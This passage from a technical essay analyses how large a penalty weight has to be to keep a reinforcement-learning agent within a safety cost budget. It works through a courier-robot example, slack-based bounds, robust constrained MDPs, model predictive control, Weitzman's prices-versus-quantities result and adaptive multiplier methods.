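Without the penalty the agent would choose x = a, and the constrained optimum is x = 0. Moving from 0 to u reduces the first term by au − ½u², or a − ½u per unit of violation. This ratio approaches a as u shrinks, so the threshold is a. When a is greater than κ, the agent increases x until the gain from moving further, a − x, has fallen to κ. The violation is therefore

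max{0, a − κ}.

If the target moves from 5 to 5.1 at a weight of 5, the violation is only 0.1, so a designer who monitors x has a chance to respond before the violation becomes large. But monitoring x gives no warning before the threshold passes the weight, because the agent chooses exactly 0 whether a is 1 or 4.99.

The two cases differ in the shape of v. The courier's v is a straight line from the budget to the full shortcut, so every unit of violation becomes profitable at the same time. In the quadratic problem the corresponding curve bends, so only a small violation is profitable at first. A CMDP with finitely many states and actions has a piecewise linear v, so its violation grows in jumps. If the agent has many options with slightly different gains per unit of cost, the jumps may be small enough to look gradual.

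Recorded cost can rise gradually even if the optimum jumped, because an agent that adapts through further training approaches its new optimum over many updates. How fast the cost rises then depends partly on how fast the agent learns, and a modest violation may be an early stage of a very large one.

### Randomised policies as a source of warning

Some agents do show signs of a shrinking margin in advance, because they choose randomly, with higher-scoring options more likely. A softmax policy gives each option a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls the randomness. Xu shows that rewarding randomness (entropy regularisation) produces a policy of this form, and that small changes in reward then cause correspondingly small changes in behaviour.

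Suppose the courier's budget is zero, so that every trip through the zone counts as one unit of violation. If the shortcut earns g more than the safe route, the threshold is g. The softmax courier takes the shortcut with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^((κ − g)/τ)).

The table compares the three cases at a weight of 5, with a temperature of 0.25 for the softmax courier.

| Threshold | Margin | Excess cost, courier that optimises exactly (budget 0.1) | Violation, quadratic problem | Probability of violation, softmax courier (budget 0) |
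|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.98 |

When the gain rises from 4 to 4.5, the softmax courier's violation rate rises about sixfold while the weight is still above the threshold. A designer who knows the temperature can even calculate the margin from the rate, since

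κ − g = τ · ln[(1 − p)/p].

If the softmax courier enters the zone on 2% of its trips, the margin is about 0.97. The margin can also be estimated from the entry rate during training. With a gain of 4 and a weight of 4.1, the courier would enter the zone on 40% of its trips, which would clearly distinguish that weight from a weight of 40.

This warning works only when the margin is small, however. With a margin of 2, the courier enters the zone about once in 3,000 trips, and with a margin of 3 about once in 160,000. A designer who sees no violations in a few hundred trips cannot distinguish a margin of 2 from one of 36. A higher temperature would make larger margins detectable, but only by causing more violations. Even at a temperature of 0.25 and a margin of 1, the courier exceeds its budget of zero on one trip in fifty, although the weight would be exact without the reward for randomness.

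A positive budget hides part of the signal. With a budget of 0.1 and the same reward for randomness, the courier takes the shortcut on exactly one trip in ten until the gain reaches about 4.45, because it uses its full penalty-free allowance. The rate then begins to rise and is 12% at a gain of 4.5. Over 100 trips, that two-point excess over the budget is smaller than the ordinary random variation of about three points.

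The signal also depends on the agent continuing to choose at random. If the developer makes the deployed robot always follow its highest-scoring policy, the jump returns. The margin must also shrink slowly enough for someone to notice. If the softmax courier with a gain of 4 discovers a way through the zone that earns 10 more than the safe route, its violation rate goes from 2% to almost 100% without passing through the values in between.

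## Choosing one weight for a range of environments

A designer cannot tell from a training run how much margin a weight has, so they might choose a weight large enough for every environment the agent could meet. A weight is uniformly exact over a set of environments if it exceeds the exactness threshold in each of them. With such a weight, an agent that re-optimises in any environment in the set stays within budget and earns as much reward as the constraint allows there.

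Suppose the courier's safe route may earn anything from 4 to 6 after deployment and its shortcut anything from 10 to 13, with the costs and the budget unchanged. The threshold is the difference between the two rewards, so it lies between 10 − 6 = 4 and 13 − 4 = 9, and any weight above 9 is uniformly exact. If only the safe route's reward falls from 6 to 4, the threshold rises to 6. If only the shortcut's reward rises from 10 to 13, the threshold rises to 7. A weight of 8 is therefore exact after either shift alone. If both happen, taking the shortcut on every trip scores 13 − 8 × 0.9 = 5.8, compared with 4.9 for the best permitted mixture, and the robot breaks the limit. A designer who checks shifts one at a time can therefore approve a weight that is too low.

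### The current state as a changing environment

Control engineers faced this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers did. In model predictive control (MPC), where the controller re-plans at every step from the current state, each state has its own threshold, even though the dynamics never change. In *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) required the weight to meet the exactness condition at every state from which the controller can satisfy the constraints. They also proposed a procedure for finding a lower bound on such a weight.

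For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the states divide into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same constraints bind and the Lagrange multipliers change linearly with the state. In a bounded region, the largest multiplier therefore occurs at a corner, and a weight above the largest corner value across all regions is enough. Finding the regions is difficult. According to *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini, 2023), Kerrigan and Maciejowski's procedure has to list every combination of constraints that might bind together, and they themselves judged it computationally intensive.

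In the test problem that Falsone and colleagues use, an object moves along a line, and the controller changes its velocity by at most 1 per step to bring it to rest at the origin. The velocity should stay between −1 and 1. A plan of three steps has three decisions and 12 constraints, which allows up to 299 combinations. By the same formula, a plan of ten steps allows about 1.2 billion. Most of them never occur at an optimum, but a full enumeration has to rule them out.

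Falsone and colleagues avoid searching for a weight by treating it as an extra coordinate alongside the state. The solution is then a linear function plus a constant on each of finitely many regions of this larger space. Some regions extend without limit in the direction of increasing weight. In these regions the solution cannot depend on the weight, because the controls are bounded and would otherwise grow indefinitely as the weight increased. Keeping only these regions gives the solution for an infinitely large weight without computing a limit.

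At a state where the controller can meet the constraints, this limiting solution is the constrained optimum. At any other state, it is the plan with the lowest objective value among those that minimize the total violation. In one test, the object started with a velocity of 4.5, and the best the controller could do was brake as hard as possible. After three steps the velocity was 1.5, low enough for the controller to satisfy the limit again.

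On any bounded set of states, some finite weight produces the limiting solution. On an unbounded set, there may be no such weight. An example is the same object with a plan of only two steps, starting at a distance L from the origin and moving towards it at a velocity of 0.5. For large L, exceeding the speed limit reduces the cost by about 2L − 3.1 per unit of violation, so the threshold is about 17 at a distance of 10 and 197 at a distance of 100. No single weight is therefore exact at every distance, even though the controller can obey the limit from any of them.

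These results only partly carry over to other kinds of shift. In the problem that Falsone and colleagues solve, the state may change the linear part of the cost and the limits of the constraints, but not the coefficients that link decisions to constraints. A change in dynamics alters those coefficients. They also note that engineers typically relax constraints on comfort or performance and keep safety constraints hard, so MPC offers less precedent for penalising safety violations than one might expect from the mathematics.

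A designer who has fully specified the set of environments can still miss its worst case. Spjøtvold, Kerrigan and colleagues, in *The Facet-to-Facet Property of Solutions to Convex Parametric Quadratic Programs*, examined algorithms that explore the regions by stepping across each side of a known region into its neighbour. Several of these algorithms look for only one neighbour per side. In an example with just three decision variables and two parameters, some sides had more than one, so the algorithms were not guaranteed to explore the whole parameter space. The problem persisted over a range of values for one of the constants, so it was not a numerical accident. If the largest multiplier lies in a region that the search missed, a weight based on the explored regions is too low. Spjøtvold and colleagues fix the search by examining a thin strip beyond each doubtful side. No comparable fix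 exists when the designer has left out a kind of environment.

### A bound from slack

For constrained Markov decision processes, a simple bound on the threshold makes it unnecessary to examine every environment. It needs one strictly feasible policy, π₀, whose cost is below the budget by the slack ξ. Take any policy π that exceeds the budget by u. If the agent follows π with probability ξ/(ξ + u) and π₀ otherwise, the excess of one cancels the slack of the other and the expected cost is exactly d. The mixture is permitted, so it cannot earn more than v(0):

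[ξ · R(π) + u · R(π₀)] / (ξ + u) ≤ v(0).

Rearranging gives

[R(π) − v(0)] / u ≤ [v(0) − R(π₀)] / ξ.

The left-hand side is π's gain per unit of violation. Since the inequality holds for every π that violates the constraint, the right-hand side is an upper bound on κ*. It also bounds the Lagrange multiplier λ* at the constrained optimum, which follows from substituting π₀ into the inequality that defines a multiplier.

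This becomes a certificate for a whole set of environments. Suppose that in each of them some policy has a slack of at least ξ, and the best permitted policy earns less than G more than that policy does. Then

κ = G/ξ

is exact in all of them. The designer does not have to know which rewards, costs or dynamics will change, as long as these two numbers hold.

In the courier's worst case, the safe route earns 4 with a slack of 0.1, and the best permitted mixture earns 4.9. The bound is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which equals the threshold. The bound is looser when the robot can cut a corner of the zone for a reward of 7. The best permitted reward is then 7 and the original safe route earns 6, so the bound is 1/0.1 = 10, three times the threshold of 10/3. Another choice of π₀ may give a smaller bound, so it helps to try several.

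Unlike the log of failed attempts, the bound gives the weight a guaranteed margin and requires data only from compliant behaviour. A designer can train one agent at a very large weight, measure how much more reward it gets than a cautious policy, and divide by the cautious policy's slack. In the courier's training environment, this gives 0.4/0.1 = 4. If the learner misses the best permitted policy, the measured gap will be too small, and so will the bound.

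The argument also requires that the agent can mix policies. For the courier that must commit permanently to one route, the safe route is the best permitted policy, so the gap is 0 and the formula gives a bound of 0, although the true threshold is about 4.44.

Theoretical work on learning usually replaces the gap with the largest reward difference that the problem allows. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, so that no policy earns more than 1/(1 − γ) in total. They show that no multiplier at the optimum exceeds

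2 / [ξ(1 − γ)],

and they keep their learned multipliers below this value during training. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.1, it is 2,000. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use the corresponding bound of 1/ξ for problems where the agent maximises its average reward per step.

If the courier's designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 13, the crude bound is 13/0.1 = 130, more than fourteen times the worst threshold in the specified set. The bound is larger only because the designer knows less about the rewards.

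### When slack runs out

To see how these bounds change when the safe route becomes less safe, suppose roadworks push it towards the edge of the restricted zone, so that each trip on it now has some cost. The safe route still earns 4, and the shortcut still earns 13 at a cost of 1.

| Cost of the safe route | Slack | Threshold | Crude bound (13 divided by the slack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 130 |
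| 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 260 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 0.11 | none | none | none |

The crude bound grows without limit while the threshold barely moves. At a cost of 0.1 the robot has no slack, yet a weight above 10 is still exact. Yu and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for average-reward problems in which the agent can travel between all the states that matter in the long run. If some policy satisfies the constraint, a finite multiplier exists, with or without slack. A designer needs slack to bound that multiplier without solving the problem.

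In the last row, every policy exceeds the budget, so the constraint is infeasible and no weight can secure compliance. The threshold is undefined because v(0) doesn't exist. The weight still affects behaviour. At a weight of 9.5, which is uniformly exact over the original set, the robot takes the shortcut on every trip and its expected cost is 1. At any weight above 9/0.89, or about 10.1, it keeps to the safe route and exceeds the budget by only 0.01. Falsone and colleagues found a similar effect in MPC, where a large enough weight makes the controller minimise the violation first.

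The designer may not want to minimise violation regardless of how much reward is lost. If the courier could also crawl along the safe route for a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.105, a weight above 600 would make it do so, giving up three-quarters of its reward to reduce the cost by 0.005. Once the constraint is infeasible, weights of 20 and 2,000 can therefore lead to different behaviour, and the designer has to decide how much reward to give up for a small reduction in violation.

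### The price of a large weight

A weight of 130 therefore does no harm if an agent optimises perfectly in a feasible environment. But learning is imperfect, and a larger weight then has both a benefit and a drawback.

The benefit is that the margin limits the damage from imperfect optimisation. A policy that exceeds the budget by u scores at least (κ − κ*) · u less than the penalised optimum. If a learner comes within ε of the best penalised score, its violation is therefore at most

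ε / (κ − κ*).

In the courier's worst case, a weight of 9.5 has a margin of 0.5. A learner that falls 0.2 short of the optimum could then exceed the budget by 0.4, which happens if it takes the shortcut on half its trips. At a weight of 20, the same shortfall allows an excess of at most 0.018. A weight barely large enough to be uniformly exact therefore guarantees that the learner stays within budget only if it optimises perfectly.

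Yu and colleagues use the same step in their proof. Their algorithm learns in an unknown environment and adds the violation accumulated so far to the agent's state. The penalty on this total is quadratic at first and then linear, with a slope of 2/ξ, twice their bound on the multiplier. The slope therefore exceeds the multiplier by at least 1/ξ, and dividing by this difference turns a bound on lost reward into a bound on violation.

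The drawback is a weaker guarantee on learning. In the same work, Yu and colleagues bound the total reward that the agent loses while learning, compared with the best permitted policy. Part of this bound is proportional to 1/ξ, so halving the slack ξ doubles that part. The bound covers the worst case, so actual learning may slow down less. Similarly, the possible error in each P3O policy update is proportional to the weight.

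If the shortfall ε is proportional to the weight, so that ε = aκ, the limit on the violation becomes aκ/(κ − κ*). This limit is 2a at twice the threshold and 1.1a at ten times the threshold, and it never falls below a. Under this assumption, a weight of about twice the worst threshold gives most of the available protection. For the courier, that weight is about 18, and raising it to 130 would add little protection.

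The size of the set matters for the same reason, since a single extreme environment determines the weight for all the others. If the cost of the courier's shortcut might also fall to just above 0.1, the worst threshold rises from 9 to almost 90, even though the robot could exceed its budget only slightly in the environments that cause the increase. A designer might reasonably leave those environments out and accept a small violation in them.

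### Environments that nobody has listed

Uniform exactness covers only the environments in the set, and future abilities are the hardest thing to include. With the safe route at 4 and a weight of 9.5, a new option whose cost c exceeds the budget is harmless only if it earns less than 4 + 9.5c. A designer can't claim that every future option will meet this condition without knowing what a future agent will be able to do. The certificate rests on a form of the same assumption, because any ability that makes violation more attractive also raises the permitted reward, through mixtures that use it occasionally. For example, a way through the zone that earns 16 would raise the gap from 0.9 to 1.2 and the threshold to 12.

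A cap on reward helps because it limits how much the robot can gain from any new ability. Suppose the designer caps the reward for each trip at 13, no trip earns less than 0, and a route with zero cost always remains available. Then no permitted policy can earn more than 13 above that route, so every weight above 130 is exact whatever new routes the robot discovers. The crude bound cannot be lowered for this much larger set of environments, because the threshold would be just below 130 if the safe route earned nothing and a new route earned 13 at a cost just above 0.1. If the designer also knew that the safe route would always earn at least 4, a weight above 90 would be enough.

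Pass-or-fail tasks have such a ceiling built in, which is why no threshold could exceed 1 in the proposed experiment with language models. Where reward is money earned or goods delivered, the designer has to impose a ceiling, and the agent then has no reason to exceed it, even by permitted means. The guarantee also depends on the slack. An agent keeps its safe options when it learns new ones, but a change in the environment can remove them. Like every penalty, this one applies to recorded cost, so it gives no protection when an agent can cause harm that the sensors miss.

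### Why robust training does not remove the problem

Uniform exactness suits agents that re-optimise. A designer who intends to freeze the policy needs one policy that obeys the limit in every environment. A robust CMDP sets out to find it. Instead of a single set of transition probabilities, it has an uncertainty set of them, and the agent solves

maximise minₚ R(π, P) subject to maxₚ C(π, P) ≤ d,

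where P ranges over the uncertainty set. The policy must stay within budget even under the least favourable dynamics, and its score is the reward under the dynamics that are worst for reward.

Suppose crossing the zone costs the courier either 1 or 2, and the rewards are again 6 and 10. The robust policy takes the shortcut on one trip in twenty and earns 6.2. A frozen robot with this policy never exceeds its budget, but it leaves half of it unused when crossings cost only 1. In that case, a robot that re-optimised at a uniformly exact weight would earn 6.4.

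A designer who enforces the robust constraint with a penalty still has to choose its weight. The general argument for exactness applies as before, with worst-case reward and worst-case cost in place of the ordinary ones, but the facts about multipliers and slack do not carry over. Ordinary CMDPs have strong duality, meaning that the best upper bound obtainable from Lagrange multipliers equals the constrained optimum. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) constructs a robust problem in which that bound and the optimum differ.

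Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with an example that has two states, call them home and a checkpoint. The agent starts at home and earns 1 for every step it spends there, but it must also visit the checkpoint often enough. At home it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and from the checkpoint the agent always returns home. The discount factor is 0.5. They require the discounted number of visits to be 1, which no policy can reach at these values. With a requirement of 1/9, the problem is feasible and there is still a gap, though a small one.

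| How often the agent tries to leave home | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 |
| 47% of the time | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Always | 1.45 | 0.22 |

The middle row is the best policy that meets the requirement. The other two rows average 1.73 in reward and 1/9 in visits, and 1.73 is also the best upper bound that a multiplier can give. In an ordinary CMDP, the agent could match this average by leaving home with a suitable probability at each step. Here no single probability works, because the suitable one depends on the dynamics. It is 47% when attempts succeed a quarter of the time, the worst case for visits, and 42% when they succeed three-quarters of the time, the worst case for reward.

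An exact penalty still exists despite this failure, but the slack certificate is no longer valid. In this example, the violation is the shortfall in visits. Giving up all visits creates a shortfall of 1/9 and raises the reward from 1.7 to 2, so the threshold is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. The policy that always tries to leave has a slack of 1/9 and earns 0.245 less than the best permitted policy, so any weight above 2.21 would be exact according to the certificate. But at a weight of 2.5, never leaving home scores 2 − 2.5/9 = 1.72, while the best permitted policy scores 1.7, so the agent ignores the requirement completely. No Lagrange multiplier exists either, since it would have to be at least 2.7 and at most 2.21.

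The failure depends on which policies the agent may use. If it could toss a coin once at the start to decide whether to always try to leave or never try, it would achieve the average of 1.73, and the gap in this example would disappear. Ma and colleagues mention earlier work that proved strong duality for a different class of policies. They also point out that algorithms that adjust a multiplier may still converge when there is a gap, although the usual guarantee no longer holds.

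Fixing the multiplier λ in advance makes an ordinary CMDP easier to solve, but not a robust one. Robust value iteration computes the value of each state under the worst possible dynamics there. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, explain that this method doesn't work for maximising reward minus λ times cost, because the dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for cost. Robust value iteration on the combined reward uses one set of dynamics for both, so its result can be too optimistic.

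In the two-state example, the better policy can depend on whether the same dynamics apply to reward and visits. Suppose each visit to the checkpoint counts for 2. If the dynamics are the same, always trying to leave is worth at least 2.22 and never leaving is worth 2, so robust value iteration selects leaving. If reward and visits are each calculated under their own worst-case dynamics, always trying to leave is worth 1.45 + 2 × 0.22 = 1.90, so never leaving is better.

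Ganguly and colleagues propose a method without multipliers. They write the objective as a cost and have the agent reduce either this cost divided by a constant λ or the worst constraint excess, whichever is larger. A large λ makes the agent deal with violations first. To guarantee that the final policy is feasible, they set λ = 2/[ξ(1 − γ)], the same expression as Zeng and colleagues' bound, so the designer again needs to know the slack. They also assume that the best permitted policy stays below the budget by ξ. The courier does not satisfy this assumption, because its best permitted policy uses the whole budget. If ξ is unknown, they can still limit the violation to a chosen tolerance, but their guarantee then requires many more iterations.

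Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, tries to reduce a constraint violation whenever the current policy violates the constraint in the worst case, and otherwise tries to improve the reward. They trained agents in a small grid world where moves never slipped and considered test conditions in which any move could slip. RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe, while a similar algorithm that ignored the uncertainty learned the shortest path, which risked violating the constraint. However, RRPO's guarantees on both reward and violation include an error that grows with the width of the uncertainty set, so widening the set as a precaution weakens them.

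Robust training also requires the designer to choose the set of environments. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, allow all transition probabilities within a certain distance of a nominal model. Such a set can cover a slippery floor or a worn motor, but not a new task that changes the rewards, a sensor that stops recording some of the cost, or an action missing from the model.

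## Adjusting the weight after deployment, or enforcing the limit directly

A designer who fixes the penalty weight before deployment can account only for the environments they anticipated. One alternative is to adjust the weight when the agent starts to exceed its limit. Another is to block behaviour that would exceed the limit instead of penalizing it.

### A fixed price or a fixed limit

When the flood cuts the reward of the courier's safe route from 6 to 4, the violation rises from 0 to 0.9 if the penalty weight is fixed at 5. If some mechanism held the courier to its budget instead, the violation would stay at 0 and the shadow price of cost would rise from 4 to 6.

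Economists know this contrast from pollution control. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares taxing pollution with setting an emission standard when the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to clean up. With full knowledge, the right tax and the right standard lead to the same result. Under uncertainty, a fixed price stabilises the marginal cost of cleaning up and lets the quantity vary, while a fixed quantity does the reverse (restated in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman, 2018).

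The 1974 paper also derives how much better or worse a price is, on average, than a quantity. For small uncertainty, the advantage of the price is

Δ = σ² · (c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost of cleaning up, c is how steeply that marginal cost rises with the amount cleaned, and b is how steeply the marginal benefit falls. If marginal cost turns out to be ε higher than the regulator expected, a taxed firm cleans up ε/c less. When c is small, a slight error about costs therefore produces a large error in quantity, and Δ becomes strongly negative.

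The courier is an extreme case of a small c, because every additional trip through the zone is worth the same to it. Each additional unit of the constrained quantity is also worth the same along any straight segment of a CMDP's perturbation function. Weitzman considered piecewise linear costs and found that setting quantities works better than setting prices along the straight segments.

An exact penalty charges nothing up to the budget and κ per unit beyond it. This makes it a two-tiered price, an instrument that Weitzman mentioned but left out of his comparison. The penalty works like a limit when the threshold is below the weight and like a price when the threshold exceeds it. In the first case, changes in the gain from violation do not affect the amount of violation.

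Weitzman's criterion is efficiency (expected benefits minus expected costs), not safety. If cleaning up becomes very expensive, it can be efficient for a firm to pollute more, and a tax allows that. A designer who sets a safety limit usually does not want a larger reward to justify more harm. The formula therefore does not settle whether to use a price or a limit for safety, but it explains why a price can miss the intended amount of violation so badly when the agent's options form a straight line.

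### Stating the limit instead of the weight

A more recent argument for limits comes from machine learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025, revised 2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not handle non-negotiable requirements by adding them to the training objective with fixed coefficients. They criticize penalties that grow linearly with the constrained quantity even when it is within the limit. They explicitly exclude classical penalties on violations, which they consider principled, so their objections only partly apply to exact penalties.

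Their first objection is that a non-convex problem may have no coefficient that gives the constrained solution. They illustrate it by minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to an upper limit on sin x. If the limit is 0.6, the solution has sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8. Minimising cos x + c · sin x instead gives x = π/2 for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for any c above 1, which meets the limit but raises cos x to 1.

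A penalty on the excess over 0.6 solves this problem if its weight is large enough. Moving from the constrained solution to x = π/2 lowers the objective by 0.8 and violates the limit by 0.4. That is a gain of 2 per unit of violation, the largest available, so any weight above 2 is exact. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution is only 0.75. Ramirez and colleagues reach that solution with a multiplier that adapts during training, but a designer who used its final value as the exactness threshold would set the penalty weight far too low.

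Their objection about tuning applies more directly. A coefficient depends on the scale and shape of the reward and cost functions, so a value that works for one task may fail on another. A constraint level is in the same units as the cost, so it carries over more naturally. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest produced average probabilities of at most 54%, and the six largest produced at least 75%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adaptive multiplier, 15 reached the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well find a suitable coefficient.

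An exact penalty is easier to tune than this in a single environment, because every weight above the threshold works. But it has the same difficulty when the environment changes, since the budget may still be what the designer wants even though the weight no longer enforces it.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit makes developers accountable. Others can check whether a model meets a given level, and relaxing that level visibly changes the problem. Lowering a coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. With an exact penalty, the budget remains on record, but a developer can still weaken it by reducing κ below the threshold. An auditor would therefore have to measure the agent's expected cost, not just read the budget.

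Such measurements have to continue after deployment. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, but they reply that penalties do not solve this problem either. An adaptive multiplier that stops changing when training ends acts as a fixed penalty weight from then on.

### Raising the price after each violation

The penalty weight could be adjusted repeatedly after deployment, much as a regulator might adjust a price. Weitzman noted that the choice between prices and quantities would stop mattering if regulators could adjust either one continually and firms responded at once. In practice, an order stays in force until someone revises it, and losses accrue in the meantime.

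The usual way to adjust the weight is the dual update, the rule described earlier for learning a multiplier λ in training. After each cost measurement, λ changes by the step size α times the excess over the budget, and the agent again maximises reward minus λ times cost.

Suppose the flooded courier starts with a multiplier of 5 and a step size α of 0.1, and re-plans after every trip. On its first trip, the shortcut is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the safe route is worth 4, so it takes the shortcut. The cost is 1, which exceeds the budget by 0.9, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 × 0.9 to 5.09. The courier keeps taking the shortcut until the multiplier passes 6. The multiplier is 5.99 on the twelfth trip and 6.08 on the thirteenth, when the courier first uses the safe route.

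From then on the multiplier falls by 0.01 on each safe trip, and the courier takes the shortcut about once every ten trips, as the budget allows. The table shows the number of consecutive violating trips for each step size, both for the flood and for the discovery of the route through the zone that earns 16.

| Step size α | Violating trips after the flood (threshold 6) | Violating trips after the discovery (threshold 10) |
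|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 112 | 556 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 56 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the multiplier stays above zero, the total excess cost equals the rise in the multiplier divided by the step size. In the flood example, with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 1.08 over the first 12 trips, so the courier exceeds its allowance by 10.8 units in total. Over 1,000 trips, this excess raises the average cost only from 0.1 to about 0.11. A guarantee about long-run average cost can therefore hold even if the courier breaks the limit on each of the first 12 trips.

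A larger step shortens this phase but makes the multiplier respond more strongly to chance variation in the measured cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, explain the weakness using control theory. The dual update adds up past violations, so it works as an integral controller, which reacts late and then overshoots. Their method also estimates the disturbance currently pushing the cost away from its target, and it reduced violations in training by up to 74%. It reacts faster than the dual update but still estimates the disturbance from costs the agent has already incurred.

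Another drawback of the dual update is that it removes the margin above the threshold. If the courier had run it before the flood, when the threshold was 4, unspent budget would have lowered the multiplier from 5 to about 4. With a step size of 0.1, the flood would then have caused 23 violating trips instead of 12. Even a small shift that raised the threshold to 4.5 would have caused some violation, which a fixed penalty weight of 5 would have prevented.

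A designer can avoid this by updating the exact penalty weight instead and never lowering it. *Exact penalty functions with multidimensional penalty parameter and adaptive penalty updates* (2021) analyses such a rule, which raises each constraint's weight in proportion to how much that constraint is violated. If the weights stay bounded and the successive solutions have a limit point, the weights converge to values high enough for exactness. The flooded courier would still break the limit on 12 trips, but after that its weight would stay at 6.08. The designer must base the update on expected cost or a long average, because on any single trip a permitted use of the shortcut looks like an excess of 0.9.

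Neither rule helps if the constraint has become infeasible. The price then rises indefinitely, which Ramirez and colleagues suggest using as a diagnostic.

### An adaptive multiplier on unseen tasks

Kwon and colleagues tested a dual update on in-context agents that had finished training. Their method, A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian), uses a trained predictor to estimate the immediate cost ĉ of every available action at each step. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by e^(−λĉ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

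The multiplier starts at zero and changes after each episode:

λ ← λ + λ_max · (C − B) / B_max,

where C is the cost of the episode, B is its budget and B_max is the largest budget used in training. The method keeps λ between 0 and the upper bound λ_max. An episode that overspends by half of B_max thus raises the multiplier by half of its whole range.

The five environments were a grid world with a hidden goal and obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks with hidden hazards (PointGoal and CarGoal), and two simulated robots with a hidden speed limit (HalfCheetah and Ant). The table compares A-Lag with Safe AD (a baseline without a multiplier) and with A-Lag's own network when the multiplier stays at zero. Costs are averages per episode, and returns are averages over the last three episodes. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

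| Environment | Upper bound λ_max | Cost, Safe AD | Cost, multiplier at zero | Cost, A-Lag | Return, Safe AD | Return, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 3.85 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 0.894 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 10.04 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 14.77 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 0.489 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 3.70 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 206.7 | 218.5 |
| Ant | 30 | 5.55 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 350.9 | 286.4 |

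A-Lag had a lower average cost than the baseline in all five environments and a lower return in four. In PointGoal and HalfCheetah, the difference in cost was within the uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. Comparing A-Lag with the same network at a multiplier of zero better measures the effect of the adjustment. The multiplier reduced cost by 17% in CarGoal and by 5% to 8% in DarkRoom, PointGoal and HalfCheetah, but raised it by 15% in Ant. A-Lag's advantage over the baseline in Ant therefore came from differences between the trained networks, not from the multiplier.

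This multiplier only reweights a frozen policy's actions and applies to all predicted cost, not only to the excess over the budget, so it is not an exact penalty weight. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that the agent stays within its budget. The experiment shows that feedback from observed costs can modestly reduce a frozen policy's cost on new tasks, but it does not measure how quickly a re-optimising agent would return to its limit.

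Kwon and colleagues had to choose the multipliers' upper bounds on training tasks, and the bounds range from 1 to 30. An adaptive multiplier still depends on such a bound, because violations cannot raise it past the bound even if a shift requires a higher value. If a courier whose multiplier is capped at 8 discovered the route earning 16, it would take that route on every trip indefinitely, because only a multiplier above 10 would stop it.

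### Testing a price before acting

The main objection to adjusting the weight is that it rises only after someone observes a violation. In the courier table, no step size reduces the number of violating trips below one. If reports of zone entries arrive 20 trips late, the courier makes 20 more violating trips, whatever the step size. Later reductions can make up for an early excess in quantities such as fuel use or wear, but not for a fatal collision. Starting with a large fixed weight makes a first violation less likely but gives no guarantee against options that nobody has listed.

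Optimisation solvers also raise penalty weights in response to violation, which is harmless in that setting. *Steering exact penalty DCA for nonsmooth DC optimization problems* (2021) describes a typical procedure. The solver replaces the constrained problem with a simpler approximation and solves the penalised version at the current weight. If the result fails a feasibility test, the solver multiplies the weight by a constant, such as 10, and solves again. It also computes the smallest achievable violation to check whether the approximated constraints are feasible.

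*An adaptive exact penalty method for nonsmooth optimal control problems* (2023) credits the underlying "steering" rules to Byrd and colleagues. Under these rules, a step that could greatly reduce the violation must also greatly improve the penalised objective. Many solvers check the weight only at the end of an iteration. *Inexact Sequential Quadratic Optimization with Penalty Parameter Updates Within the QP Solve* (2018) moves the update into the calculation of the step, so the solver can correct the weight before taking the step.

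A solver's violations are harmless because nobody acts on its trial solutions until it has finished. A deployed agent that learns by trial and error carries out its trial solutions, so its violations can cause harm.

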